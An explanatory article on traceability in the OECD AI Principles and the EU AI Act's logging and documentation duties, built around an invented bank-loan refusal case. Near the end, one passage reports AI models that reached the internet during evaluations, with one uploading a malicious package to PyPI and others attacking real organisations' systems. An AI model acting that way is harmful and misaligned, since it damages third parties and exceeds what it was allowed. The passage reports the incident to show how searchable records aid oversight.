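# Traceability in the OECD AI Principles: records of datasets, processes and decisions

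## What the OECD text says and why it moved in 2024

In artificial intelligence (AI), traceability is the ability to follow a system's output back through recorded data, processes and decisions. If a bank's software refuses a loan, traceable records let someone find out later which version of the software refused it, what data it used and who decided how it should work. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries, asks for traceability in one sentence of its Recommendation on AI, better known as the OECD AI Principles.

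Ministers adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on 22 May 2019. It contains five principles for trustworthy AI, numbered 1.1 to 1.5, and five recommendations to governments. According to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the 36 countries then in the OECD signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. The OECD's *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) counted 46 "Adherents", its word for governments that have signed up, as of December 2023. These were all 38 members and eight other countries. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025 as one of ten non-members, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025).

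These governments took on no legal duty, because the OECD chose to issue the principles as a Recommendation rather than a Decision, its binding type of instrument. The OECD explains that a Recommendation expresses a political commitment, and that the other Adherents expect each government to do its best to follow it. *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD post on the 2024 revision, presents this as an advantage, since governments can fit the principles to national conditions at a pace they can manage. However, nobody can enforce the traceability sentence against a company unless a government writes that duty into its own law.

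The Council has revised the Recommendation twice. In November 2023 it changed only the definition of an AI system. On 3 May 2024 it made much broader changes, including moving the traceability sentence from the principle on safety to the principle on accountability. The 2024 version was still current in the OECD's compendium of legal instruments in 2026.

An *AI actor* is anyone with an active role in the lifecycle of an AI system, including those who deploy or operate it. The *AI system lifecycle* runs from planning and data collection through building, testing, deployment and monitoring to retirement. The Recommendation does not define *traceability*, but the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026) describes it as an effort to keep a record of the provenance (the origin and history) of data, processes, code and other elements of a system's development. *Transparency* means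 giving people meaningful information about a system, and a company can keep excellent records without disclosing any of them. *Auditability* means that an AI system's algorithms, data and design processes can be assessed, which is hard to do without records of them.

### The sentence, phrase by phrase

The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) states in paragraph 1.5(b) that "AI actors" "should ensure traceability". It uses *should* rather than *must*, in keeping with its non-binding status. "AI actors" covers both the firm that trains a model and the firm that runs it, and the sentence does not divide the work between them. The paragraph before it makes actors accountable "based on their roles", and the paragraph after it has them manage risk according to their roles and "their ability to act". A general clause ahead of the principles partly fills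 the gap by calling on AI actors to implement them according to their respective roles. It remains open whether a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool should hold records about the training data or only know whom to ask.

The text is less clear about whether sellers of data are AI actors. In 1.5(c), the OECD lists suppliers of "AI knowledge" alongside AI actors, as though they were separate parties, and it defines AI knowledge to cover data, code and models. But collecting and processing data is a phase of the lifecycle, so a company that does this would seem to be an AI actor. This matters because a dataset's history usually begins with whoever gathered it.

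The text then says that actors should be able to trace "datasets, processes and decisions made during the AI system lifecycle". The list is open because it follows the word "including", so an organisation could reasonably add code or model versions. The English leaves some doubt about whether "made during" applies to all three nouns. The OECD's *Recommandation révisée du Conseil sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024), the equally official French version, applies the phrase only to decisions, since the participle *prises* agrees with *décisions* alone. This is the sensible reading, because a dataset may be much older than the system trained on it.

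"Decisions" in this list can mean the choices people make while building and running a system, such as leaving postcodes out of a credit model or accepting a certain error rate, or what the system itself decides, such as refusing an applicant's loan. Design choices are recorded in minutes, test reports and version histories, whereas the system's own decisions are recorded in a log, an automatic record of events during operation. An organisation could have complete records of its design choices and still be unable to say what its system decided on a given day.

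The OECD has used wording that fits both meanings of "decisions", the developers' choices and the system's own decisions. *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, an OECD web page that explains the principle, describes organisations demonstrating accountability by "providing documentation on key decisions throughout the AI system lifecycle". The 2026 guidance refers more plainly to "relevant decisions made during system development". In its 2024 report to the Council, however, the OECD described a growing demand for tools "to document AI system decisions". The Recommendation's definition of an AI system also fits the second meaning, because it lists decisions among the outputs a system generates. Operation is also a phase of the lifecycle, so a decision the system produces in use is literally made during the lifecycle.

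"Decisions" probably means the developers' choices. If it meant only the system's decisions, the OECD would be asking actors to trace one kind of output so that somebody could analyse outputs, which would be a clumsy request. Under either reading, actors need to keep some record of the system's outputs and the inputs that produced them, because the purpose of the sentence is to make those outputs analysable.

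That purpose has two parts, the analysis of the system's outputs and "responses to inquiry". The English is ambiguous here too, since it could also mean the analysis of outputs and the analysis of responses. The French version rules out the second reading because its records serve to permit *l'analyse des résultats* and *le traitement des demandes d'information*, the handling of requests for information. The French also suggests a fairly low threshold for what counts as an inquiry. An English reader may think of a formal investigation, but a *demande d'information* could come from a customer. The OECD does not specify who may inquire, or that the inquirer may see the records. An organisation has to be able to answer, but principle 1.3, on transparency, covers what it owes to the people affected by a system.

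The sentence ends with two qualifiers. Traceability should be "appropriate to the context", so records for a film recommendation service can be less detailed than those for a tool that ranks patients for surgery. It should also be "consistent with the state of the art". An actor therefore need not do what no known technique allows, such as attributing every sentence of a chatbot's answer to particular training documents, but records that were adequate a few years ago may become inadequate as techniques improve. The OECD attaches no retention period, format or list of contexts to either phrase, so two organisations with very different records could both claim, in good faith, to be following the principle.

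### From 1.4 to 1.5

The table compares the 2019 and 2024 versions. The text of November 2023 matches that of 2019 on every line.

| | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the sentence | 1.4(b), under robustness, security and safety | 1.5(b), under accountability |
| What "to this end" refers to | AI systems that are robust, secure and safe | AI actors who are accountable for proper functioning and for respecting the other principles |
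| What actors should trace | Datasets, processes and decisions | The same |
| Purposes | Analysis of "outcomes"; responses to inquiry | Analysis of "outputs"; responses to inquiry |
| Qualifiers | Context; "state of art" | Context; "state of the art" |
| Principle 1.5 as a whole | One sentence, without traceability | Three paragraphs: accountability, traceability, risk management |
| Length of the traceability sentence | 45 words | 46 words |
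| Length of the risk management paragraph | 46 words | 88 words |

The largest change is in what the opening phrase, "To this end", refers to, since its wording stayed the same. In 2019 it referred to 1.4(a), under which AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifecycle, so traceability was a means of making a system safe. Since 2024 it has referred to 1.5(a), so the purpose of traceability is now accountability. Under 1.5(a), AI actors, which are organisations and people, should be accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems and for respecting "the above principles", meaning 1.1 to 1.4.

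If a recruitment tool never crashed and resisted attack but ranked women below equally qualified men, the complaint would have fallen under principle 1.2, on fairness, in the 2019 text. The traceability sentence, in principle 1.4, was only indirectly relevant. The OECD asked readers to consider the principles as a whole, and the risk management paragraph, then also in 1.4, already listed bias and privacy among the risks. Under the 2024 text, actors are accountable for fairness, among other things, so fairness is one of the purposes of the records.

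The change from "outcomes" to "outputs" looks like a tidying of terms, and the case for a deliberate narrowing is weak. The OECD made the same substitution in principle 1.3, and "outputs" had been part of its definition of an AI system since November 2023. The French text supports this reading. The 2019 *Recommandation du Conseil sur l'intelligence artificielle* already used the phrase *résultats produits par lesdits systèmes d'IA* (results produced by the systems), and the 2024 version kept the word *résultats*. The English change can still look like a narrowing because an output is what the system produces, such as a risk score of 0.8, while an outcome could be what happens next, when a caseworker reads the score and stops a benefit. Tracing the outcome would also require records of the caseworker's conduct.

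### What accountability means here

Since the traceability sentence now serves accountability, its scope depends on what the OECD means by accountability. On its page about principle 1.5, the OECD distinguishes accountability from responsibility and liability, and notes that the meanings of all three terms vary across cultures and languages.

- **Accountability** implies an ethical, moral or other expectation, for example in a code of conduct, that guides what people and organisations do and allows them to explain the reasons for their decisions and actions. If something goes wrong, it also implies acting to secure a better outcome in future.
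- **Responsibility** can carry ethical or moral expectations too, but people use it in legal and non-legal settings alike to refer to a causal link between an actor and an outcome.
- **Liability** generally refers to the adverse legal consequences of what a person or organisation did or failed to do.

If a hospital's triage software puts a seriously ill patient at the back of the queue, the question of responsibility is whether the vendor's choice of training data caused the error. Liability is about whether the hospital must pay damages, which a court would decide under national law. Accountability is the expectation that the vendor and the hospital can each show how they made sure the software worked, explain what they did and correct the error. Good records would help with all three, but the OECD ties them only to accountability, and keeping records neither creates nor removes liability.

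Other OECD texts separate these terms less clearly. In the 2024 report to the Council, accountability includes the expectation that organisations will "be held responsible for" the proper functioning of their systems. The French heading of 1.5 is *Responsabilité*, which can translate more than one of the English terms. Still, a recurring element in the OECD's accounts is that organisations should both ensure and demonstrate that a system works properly. Demonstrating this is hard without records, so the accountability principle is a natural place for the traceability sentence.

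### The OECD's reason for the move

The OECD gives its reason for the move in paragraph 49 of the report to the Council. It wrote that work on accountability had highlighted the need for traceability and systematic risk management. Both were originally under the safety principle, but it was "now clear" that they apply across all the value-based principles and all phases of the lifecycle, so they belonged under accountability. That work presumably includes *Advancing accountability in AI* (2023), an OECD study of how to combine risk management frameworks with the AI system lifecycle. The report cites this study in its section on accountability.

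Only the argument about the other principles supports the move. Records of data and design choices bear on privacy, fairness and transparency as much as on safety, and 1.5 is the only principle that refers back to all the rest. That traceability applies to all phases is not a reason to move it, because the 2019 sentence already covered decisions made during the lifecycle and the safety principle applied throughout the "entire lifecycle". The OECD does not cite, in that paragraph, any case in which the old placement had misled someone. The move seems to be a reasonable structural correction.

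The OECD also says, in the background note to the current Recommendation, that the text on traceability and risk management "was further elaborated and moved". This is accurate for risk management. That paragraph nearly doubled in length, adding a call for responsible business conduct, a passage on co-operation with suppliers, users and others, and a longer list of risks that includes labour and intellectual property rights. The traceability sentence has only two changes, the addition of the missing article in "state of the art" and the replacement of one noun, so the 2024 text adds no detail on what to record.

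The lifecycle to which the sentence refers did grow a little. The 2019 definition had four phases and treated retirement as a decision that might come up during operation. The 2024 definition has seven, lists retirement as its own phase, and explicitly includes adapting an existing model to a specific task. A firm that fine-tunes (trains further) another company's model can therefore see more easily than in 2019 that the sentence covers its own choices. The OECD regarded the new definition as clearer but the same in substance, so it probably doesn't extend what the sentence covers.

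The OECD's explanatory pages do not fully reflect the 2024 change. The traceability sentence is now in Principle 1.5, but the explanation of traceability is still on the page for its former place, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*. That page mainly describes traceability as recording where the data came from, how they were cleaned and what metadata describe them; an organisation need not always keep the data as well. This explanation covers datasets but leaves out processes and decisions. The page for Principle 1.5 covers documenting key decisions, but uses the word "traceability" only in the text of the principle itself, so a reader needs both pages to understand the OECD's view.

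### What governments had done by 2024

The 2024 report also reviewed implementation. It relies largely on a survey in which national contact points report their own AI policies twice a year. By January 2024, the resulting database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. The OECD gave two examples for traceability, under a heading about maintaining "records of data characteristics".

One is Türkiye's National Data Dictionary, a plan to inventory the country's data and set up processes for managing and monitoring it. The other is a United States presidential memorandum on protecting the country's advantage in AI, whose aims include better access to high-quality and "completely traceable" federal data, models and computing resources.

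These examples show that two governments considered the documentation of data worth a national policy, but they are thin evidence that AI actors ensure traceability. Both are statements of intent, since efforts to introduce the Turkish dictionary were "currently underway" and the American memorandum "aims at" an improvement. Both concern data or resources at the start of the chain. Neither includes a case in which someone traced an output of a working system back or used the records to answer an inquiry, which are the two purposes in the OECD's own sentence. The OECD presents both as ways of implementing principle 1.4, and Türkiye reported that its national AI strategy integrates or draws on the OECD AI Principles, but the report contains no account of how far the Recommendation shaped either measure. The OECD concluded that Adherents had made progress on principle 1.4, but that conclusion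 covers the whole principle, including Canada's mandatory impact assessments for automated decisions in federal institutions and several countries' laws on self-driving cars.

A page later, under accountability, the OECD reported on legislation that requires organisations to document the proper functioning of AI systems throughout their lifecycle. It named a Canadian bill and the EU AI Act, which requires technical documentation. Such legislation is more relevant to the processes and decisions in the traceability sentence than an inventory of national data is. Unlike the Recommendation, it can also bind the companies that build the systems.

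## What records make a decision traceable, and who may see them

In an invented case, a self-employed electrician applies to a bank on 4 March for a loan of €15,000. The bank's model estimates a 23% chance that she will default. The bank refuses everyone above 20%, so she receives a refusal within a minute. She complains, and an investigator at the bank has to find out what happened.

### Tracing the refusal back

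The investigator starts from the refusal and works backwards. Each step needs a different record.

| Step | Record needed | What the investigator finds | What nobody could answer without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Log entry with the applicant's data as the model received them | Her income, debts and employment status are all correct | Did the model score her on wrong data? |
| Model version | Version number and score in the same log entry | Version 4.2 produced the 23% | Which model should the bank examine, if it has since replaced that one? |
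| Decision threshold | Dated history of the cut-off | The bank lowered it from 25% to 20% in January | Would she have got the loan in December? |
| Training run | Code, settings and data behind each version | Run 118 produced version 4.2 from dataset version 7 | What did the model learn from, and could the bank rebuild it? |
| Dataset version | Source, processing steps and a fingerprint of the file | A conversion script counted agreed payment holidays as missed payments | Was the fault already there when the bank trained the model? |
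| Approvals | Name, date, reason and evidence for each choice | The credit committee approved the threshold; a data manager approved the dataset after checking 200 rows, none with a payment holiday | Who accepted each risk, and what did they know? |

The refusal has two causes. The bank would have lent to her under December's threshold, despite her score. The score was also wrong, because self-employed borrowers had taken most of the payment holidays and the model learned from the miscoded data that self-employed people miss payments. The bank corrects the dataset and retrains the model, which now puts her risk at 14%, below either threshold. Without the dataset record, the bank might have defended the refusal as a result of its stricter lending policy.

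These records are useful only if they are linked. The software standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, quoted in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), defines traceability as the degree to which a relationship can be established between things such as requirements, system elements and tests. In practice, organisations approximate this with ticket keys, build numbers and consistent identifiers. At the bank, the log entry must include "4.2", the entry for version 4.2 must identify run 118, and the entry for run 118 must identify dataset version 7. If an engineer had later saved a corrected file under the old name, these links would have led the investigator to the wrong data. A fingerprint guards against this because it is a short code computed from the file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

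A bank that rents its model from an outside company can lose track of which version it is using. The Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning warns that providers update and withdraw the models they host, so a system can change without any action by its operator unless the operator has fixed ("pinned") the version. The institute adds that organisations usually don't discover that records are missing until an incident in which they need them.

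The approvals are easy to neglect because no software generates them. *AI System Documentation*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), says that tracing developers' decisions and reviewing the data can help to find and remedy bias. It also describes a framework from the US Government Accountability Office that covers the provenance of training data, test results, key design choices and change logs. A signature alone would have shown the investigator who approved dataset version 7, but the note about the 200 rows also shows how the fault got through.

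### Tracing a faulty dataset forward

The complaint concerned one person, but the fault may have affected many others. To find them, the bank has to trace in the other direction, from dataset version 7 to every model and decision that depended on it.

Three models turn up. The first is version 4.2, and the second is version 4.3, which engineers made by training version 4.2 further on newer data. The newer data were sound, but version 4.3 may still have inherited the fault, and a search for models trained directly on dataset version 7 would miss it. The third is a credit card model trained on an extract saved under another name. To find all three, the bank needs records that link models to earlier models and datasets to the files they came from.

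The bank can then see from the logs that the three models made 52,000 decisions, including 9,400 refusals. It runs the refused applications through corrected models, and 610 of them now pass. It can write to those 610 applicants, most of whom never complained. It should check the approvals too, since correcting the data may raise other people's estimated risk. The bank can do all this only if it has kept the original inputs as well as the scores. Keeping them reduces applicants' privacy, and how long a firm must keep them is partly for legislators to decide.

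An organisation that can trace a model back to its dataset cannot necessarily trace a dataset forward to every model that used it. If each model's documentation names its dataset, an investigator can find the data behind a model in minutes. Finding every model that used a particular dataset would mean opening the documentation of every model the bank has ever built, unless the bank keeps a register that staff can search by dataset. The bank's records also don't cover how other organisations use its data. If it had sold dataset version 7 to another lender, it could warn that lender, but only the lender's records could identify the applicants affected there.

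### Traceability, transparency and auditability

The bank could keep traceable records, inform applicants, or open its model to an assessor. To some extent, it could do any one of these without the other two.

Suppose it keeps every record in the table but sends applicants a one-line refusal and deletes old models and their training data. Staff could still trace the refusal back to run 118 and the people who approved it, so the decision would be traceable. But the applicant would learn only that they were refused, and an assessor would have no model to test.

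A bank could instead offer little beyond transparency. Its website might truthfully explain that AI scores applications and that income, debts and payment history are the main factors. But if the bank keeps no logs and gives assessors no access, nobody can confirm that those factors decided the electrician's case.

As an example of auditability, suppose the bank keeps no history and publishes nothing, but lets an assessor run the live model in confidence. The assessor submits 10,000 pairs of made-up applications that differ only in employment status and finds that self-employed applicants score worse. This is a real audit finding, but the assessor cannot tell whether the same model produced the refusal of 4 March.

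Traceability and auditability are harder to separate in this last case, because without records the assessor can test the model but can't examine how the bank designed it. Institutions differ on how closely the two are connected. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, in its second edition of 2024, makes the weakest claim. It says that traceability and logging can help to enable auditability, which does not require open publication. The OECD's due diligence guidance calls traceability "essential" for auditing a system. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, nearly merges the two by describing auditability as the process of documenting every stage of the lifecycle accessibly. The EU-U.S. wording seems the most accurate, because an assessor can learn something from a live model even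 without records. Merging the terms would also let a bank point to excellent paperwork while refusing to let anyone test the model.

The two terms also appear under different headings. In its 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI put traceability under transparency, next to explainability, and auditability under accountability. The OECD put traceability under safety in 2019 and moved it to accountability in 2024. The EU-US document lists auditability under governance.

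These choices probably reflect what each institution wanted the records for, because one log entry can serve several purposes. At the bank, the entry for 4 March helps staff explain the refusal to the applicant (transparency), find a fault that affects other people (safety) and establish who approved what (accountability). One advantage of the OECD's current placement is that readers are unlikely to mistake traceability for a duty to publish. If it were listed under transparency, they could reasonably assume that the records are meant for the public.

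### What the applicant should learn

Digital Policy Alert's *Operationalising the OECD AI Principle 1.3* summarises principle 1.3 of the OECD Recommendation as saying that those who build and run AI should foster a general understanding of it, make people aware when they are interacting with it and provide information on the factors behind its output. The principle also aims to enable people harmed by an output to challenge it. Paragraph 1.5(b), by contrast, concerns what the organisation itself can find out.

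Under 1.3, the bank would tell the electrician that it used AI and that her employment status counted heavily against her. This would be true, but not enough for her to find the fault. She would check the data the bank held on her, find them correct and have no reason to suspect a conversion script that mishandled other people's payment holidays. Her chance of a successful challenge depends on somebody with access to the records following them on her behalf. A useful answer would then include the fault and her corrected score.

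Neither principle entitles the applicant to the records themselves, and there are good reasons to withhold some of them. The dataset contains other customers' financial information. Under the OECD's guidance, transparency need not extend to proprietary code or datasets unless the law requires it, partly because these may be too complex to help anyone understand an outcome. The guidance also recommends fitting disclosures to their audiences, in formats ranging from AI "nutrition labels" to technical reports. It would be sensible to give the applicant the main factors in the decision and the result of the investigation, and to give an auditor the model and the full records in confidence.

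### Kroll's case for traceability

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll makes the most developed argument for treating traceability as a principle in its own right. Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) starts from the problem that almost everyone wants computer systems to be accountable, but few can say how to achieve this. Kroll proposes a demanding form of traceability, in which an organisation must establish how a system worked, how it came to exist and for what purpose, in a way that explains the system's behaviour. The records must therefore connect the system's mechanics to governance goals and to the human decisions behind the system.

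Purpose is the important addition. Suppose the bank had built version 4.2 to choose which existing customers should receive credit card offers, and a manager later reused it to refuse loans. Every technical link in the table could be intact, but the complaint would still depend on the decision to reuse the model, which the table does not record.

Kroll reviewed AI principles and policy documents from around the world, derived software requirements from them and matched these with the available tools. Such requirements make the principle operational. An engineer cannot build software from the instruction "be accountable", but a bank can pick a refusal at random and check whether its staff can reach the dataset and the approver. The comparison also exposed gaps between what traceability requires and what practitioners have. Kroll argues that traceability shows how, when and why disclosure can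 serve accountability, which implies that disclosure is a means and can be badly chosen. The bank in the earlier example chose badly when it used its website to disclose information that could not settle any complaint.

*From Traceability to Justifiability*, a later paper on software engineering done partly by AI agents, distinguishes how things relate from whether the evidence justified a step. At the bank, traceability means being able to find the data manager's approval and the 200 rows behind it. The approval was plainly not justified, because that sample did not contain a single payment holiday. The paper presents justifiability as building on traceability, and notes that some existing definitions of traceability already lean towards it. One of them, from a technical report on configuration management, concerns the degree to which each element of a product "establishes its reason for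 existing". Kroll also wanted records to illuminate the decisions behind a system, so the two positions are closer than the newer paper's title suggests, although someone who understands a decision may still need to judge it.

### What the OECD advises organisations to record

The earlier of the OECD's two sets of advice, a 2023 study of accountability, is mostly about managing risk. The OECD's summary of the study lists four steps: define the scope and context, assess the risks, treat them, and govern the whole process. Record-keeping belongs to the last step, which includes documenting the process and its outcomes. An organisation that followed these steps would have a good account of which risks it considered and what it did about them. The summary does not address individual outputs.

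The due diligence guidance of 2026 is more specific. The OECD suggests that enterprises could document the following, where relevant and feasible:

- the system's uses and risks
- data sources, and how the enterprise collected and processed the data
- the complete code, including the libraries it needs
- how to run the code so that it reproduces the same outputs, with parameters and computing requirements
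- how people use the outputs, and whether an AI system generated them
- the plan for monitoring the system, with performance metrics, thresholds and expected behaviour
- the model's limitations and biases, and how the enterprise communicates them.

Elsewhere, the guidance recommends an up-to-date registry of AI systems, documented roles and responsibilities, and records of test sets, metrics and testing tools. It also includes choices about human review and appeals among the decisions to trace.

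A bank that followed the list could reconstruct run 118 and would probably have a description of the conversion script. The list covers the top rows of the table much less well. It does not mention a log of individual decisions, and its "thresholds" belong to the monitoring plan, so they need not include the 20% cut-off for loans. The guidance says that traceability often captures detail such as "the input data or model", but a bank could complete every item on the list and still not know what input its model received on 4 March, which would leave it with nothing to run through the rebuilt model. This gap is serious for loans because the guidance lists credit scoring among its examples of potentially high-risk uses.

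The guidance sets lower expectations for companies that only use AI systems. They should understand where they use AI and, for riskier systems, ask the developer about risks, mitigation and results. The OECD thus leans towards buyers knowing whom to ask rather than holding the training records themselves. That works as long as the developer is still in business and willing to answer.

### What complete records cannot do

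Even with every record in the table, the bank may be unable to say why the model arrived at 23%. This depends on the type of model. A traditional scorecard adds up points for income, debts and so on, so the record of the calculation is also the explanation. Suppose instead that version 4.2 consists of 400 decision trees, each of which adds a small amount to the score or subtracts one:

score = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f₄₀₀(x)

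Here x is the applicant's data, each f is one tree, and a fixed formula converts the total into a probability. The investigator has x and all 400 trees and can reproduce the 23% exactly. But employment status may appear in 90 of the trees, combined with different incomes and debts in each, and none of the trees contains anything a person would recognise as a reason.

The investigator can change "self-employed" to "employed" and run the model again. If the risk falls to 15%, employment status made a large difference for this applicant, but the result does not show why the model treats self-employed people as risky. Retraining the model on corrected data gave better evidence of the reason, because it changed the suspected cause and the score fell. Both experiments needed good records, but someone still had to devise and run the experiments. In its guidance, the OECD defines explainability separately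 from traceability and warns that requiring explainability can make some systems less accurate, because developers may have to reduce the variables to a number that a person can follow.

The second limit is that records help only if someone looks at them. The fault in dataset version 7 was in the records from the day the conversion script ran, but nobody noticed it until a customer complained.

The AI company Anthropic faced this problem on a far larger scale in 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, it searched its stored records of model activity and found four models that had reached the open internet during evaluations. The set-up described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code.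 Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, and an internal research model attacked other organisations' systems.

The transcripts were valuable here because Anthropic could search them. It could also trace all four cases to evaluations built by one outside partner, a connection nobody could have made from a single transcript. One person reading a transcript a minute, day and night, would need more than 900 years to read them all, so review has to be largely automatic, and an automatic search finds only the kinds of problem it was designed to find. The Next Web writes that the model "believed" it was in a simulation. A transcript can establish what information the model received, but we can only infer, however plausibly, that this information caused its behaviour.

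## The EU AI Act's logging duties

The EU AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, will make part of this record-keeping compulsory. Its logging duties cover only *high-risk AI systems*, which face the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. These systems include software that assesses people's creditworthiness, so the loan model in the invented case would qualify. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems like the bank's.

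The Act divides the duties between two parties. The *provider* develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system under its authority. The bank is both, because it built its model for its own use.

### What Article 12 requires

The first paragraph of Article 12, available on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of automatically recording events, or logs, over their lifetime. The duty to keep those logs comes from later articles, not from this paragraph.

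To ensure "a level of traceability" of the system's functioning that suits its intended purpose, the second paragraph requires the system to be able to record events relevant to three tasks.

The first purpose is to identify situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which somebody may have substantially modified it. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements), and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. At the bank, the log might show a sudden rise in refusals of self-employed applicants. The second purpose is post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects evidence of how the system performs after release. The third is to let the deployer monitor the system in operation, following the provider's instructions.

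These three purposes do not include answering complaints, although the OECD sentence includes "responses to inquiry". A log that serves these purposes will often help with a complaint, but a provider could design one around overall error rates and be unable to reconstruct the electrician's refusal.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that the Act never defines "traceability" and uses the word only once in its record-keeping provisions for high-risk systems, in Article 12(2). The preamble suggests that the term covers more than logging. Recital 71 connects traceability with information on how a system was developed and how it performs, and calls for technical documentation alongside the logs.

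For most systems, the Act doesn't list what a log entry must contain. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to Article 12, recommends starting with the risks, working out which events would reveal each one, and asking the developers whether existing logs capture them. To check whether a loan model treats self-employed people unfairly, for example, a bank would need to log at least the employment status, score, model version and time of each decision. The guide also puts dataset versioning and experiment tracking under Article 12. Both are good engineering practice, but including them is a broad reading of the article, which concerns how the system functions rather than how it is developed.

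### The minimum log for remote biometric identification

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification systems, and Article 12(3) sets out the minimum they must log. These systems recognise people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database.

Suppose the police search a database of custody photographs for a face in a still from a shop's camera. The system returns a match with a man who was abroad that day. The log must show:

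- when the search started and ended, say 14:02 and 14:09
- which reference database the system searched
- the input that led to the match, in this case the still
- who verified the result.

An investigator could use these entries to check whether the man's photograph had the wrong name attached, run the still again and question the officers who confirmed the match. There should normally be at least two such officers, because Article 14(5) forbids a deployer to act on an identification unless two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

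The list does not include the similarity score, the threshold for a match or the software version. The general rule in Article 12(2) may well require some of these, but the provider has to work out which. The list also covers only input that produced a match, so the police do not have to store the face of every passer-by. However, if the system failed to recognise a wanted person, the minimum log would not contain the image.

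### Who keeps the log, and for how long

Article 19(1), which Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* reproduces, requires providers to keep logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Each must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months. For example, a vendor that hosts a loan model may hold the logs, but a bank that runs a bought model on its own servers probably holds them itself.

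Six months is a short time to keep logs of loan decisions. The entry for 4 March could be gone by mid-September, and if the applicant complained in October, nobody could recover her input. A search for other people harmed by the faulty dataset would also be limited to the previous six months. The bank should arguably keep its logs for longer, because the retention period has to suit the system's purpose and a refused loan can affect someone for years, but the Act does not specify how much longer. For financial institutions, Article 19(2) makes the logs part of the documentation they already keep under financial services law. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* objects that lawmakers did not design those rules for this kind of causal investigation, so the records may lack the necessary detail.

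Data protection law can limit how long logs are kept. The six-month minimum applies unless EU or national law provides otherwise, "in particular" the law on personal data. The aai-institute guide tells readers to keep logs for the longer of the two periods when another law also applies, but the exception has no such rule and could shorten the period as well as lengthen it. The exception probably won't often shorten it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets no fixed period but allows organisations to keep personal data only for as long as their purpose requires. A legal duty to hold logs for six months is a good reason to keep them that long, but the bank would need to justify keeping them for another five years.

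The conflict is sharper for sensitive data. The European Union amended the Act to confirm that data protection law applies to personal data processed under it, and added Article 4a on testing for bias. This article allows a provider to exceptionally process data such as applicants' ethnicity to find out whether a model disadvantages a group. The provider must record why it needed the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An auditor could later read the reasons but could not repeat the test on the same data.

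### When authorities may obtain it

Under Article 21(2), a provider must give a competent authority access to the logs under the provider's control if the authority makes a reasoned request. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* notes that the article does not itself specify what logs must contain, so the authority receives only what the system recorded, even if that is inadequate.

Under the amended Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, request records through the market surveillance authority, the regulator that supervises AI systems on sale or in use. The authority must grant access to records kept under the Act where the body needs them for its mandate, and obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary. These bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask a company directly.

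The electrician has no right under Article 21 to see the log, but Article 86 will entitle her to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. She may also be able to obtain her own personal data under the GDPR. The bank could meet both obligations without showing her the conversion script that caused the error.

### Datasets, processes and decisions in the Act

Logging covers only part of what the OECD asks actors to trace. Most of the rest belongs in the technical documentation, which Article 11 requires the provider to prepare before release and keep up to date. Annex IV lists its contents.

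| OECD object | Where the Act covers it | What the provider must document | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Article 10, Annex IV | Where the data came from, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them | Ten years |
| Processes | Articles 11 and 17, Annex IV | Development steps, tests, risk management and quality control | Ten years |
| Decisions by developers | Article 17, Annex IV | Main design choices and the reasons for them, signed test reports, staff responsibilities | Ten years |
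| Decisions by the system | Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Events while the system operates | Six months |

Article 18 sets the ten-year period, which starts when the provider places the system on the market or puts it into service. The period applies to the technical and quality management documentation, but not to the logs. Three years after the refusal, the bank could still have full documentation of how it built version 4.2 but no record of the decision about the electrician.

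"Decisions" in the OECD sentence probably means the developers' choices. If so, Article 12 doesn't directly cover datasets, processes or decisions. It is still necessary, because the technical documentation doesn't record individual outputs.

The Act does not require its two sets of records to refer to each other. Annex IV asks for the system's version and its relation to earlier ones, but Article 12 does not expressly require a log entry to include the version number, though a sensible provider would add it. The Act also does not require a register that staff can search by dataset, so the bank would have to rely on its own arrangements to trace a faulty dataset to every model that used it.

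The European Union relaxed one of these duties in 2026 and strengthened another. Small and medium-sized companies could already submit the Annex IV material in simplified form, and now somewhat larger "small mid-caps" can too. The strengthened duty applies when a system changes purpose. If a bank buys a model that selects people to receive credit card offers and uses it to refuse loans, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. The original provider must then supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give the bank access for testing. The original provider is exempt from these duties if it clearly specified that its product should not be turned into a high-risk system.

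### General-purpose models

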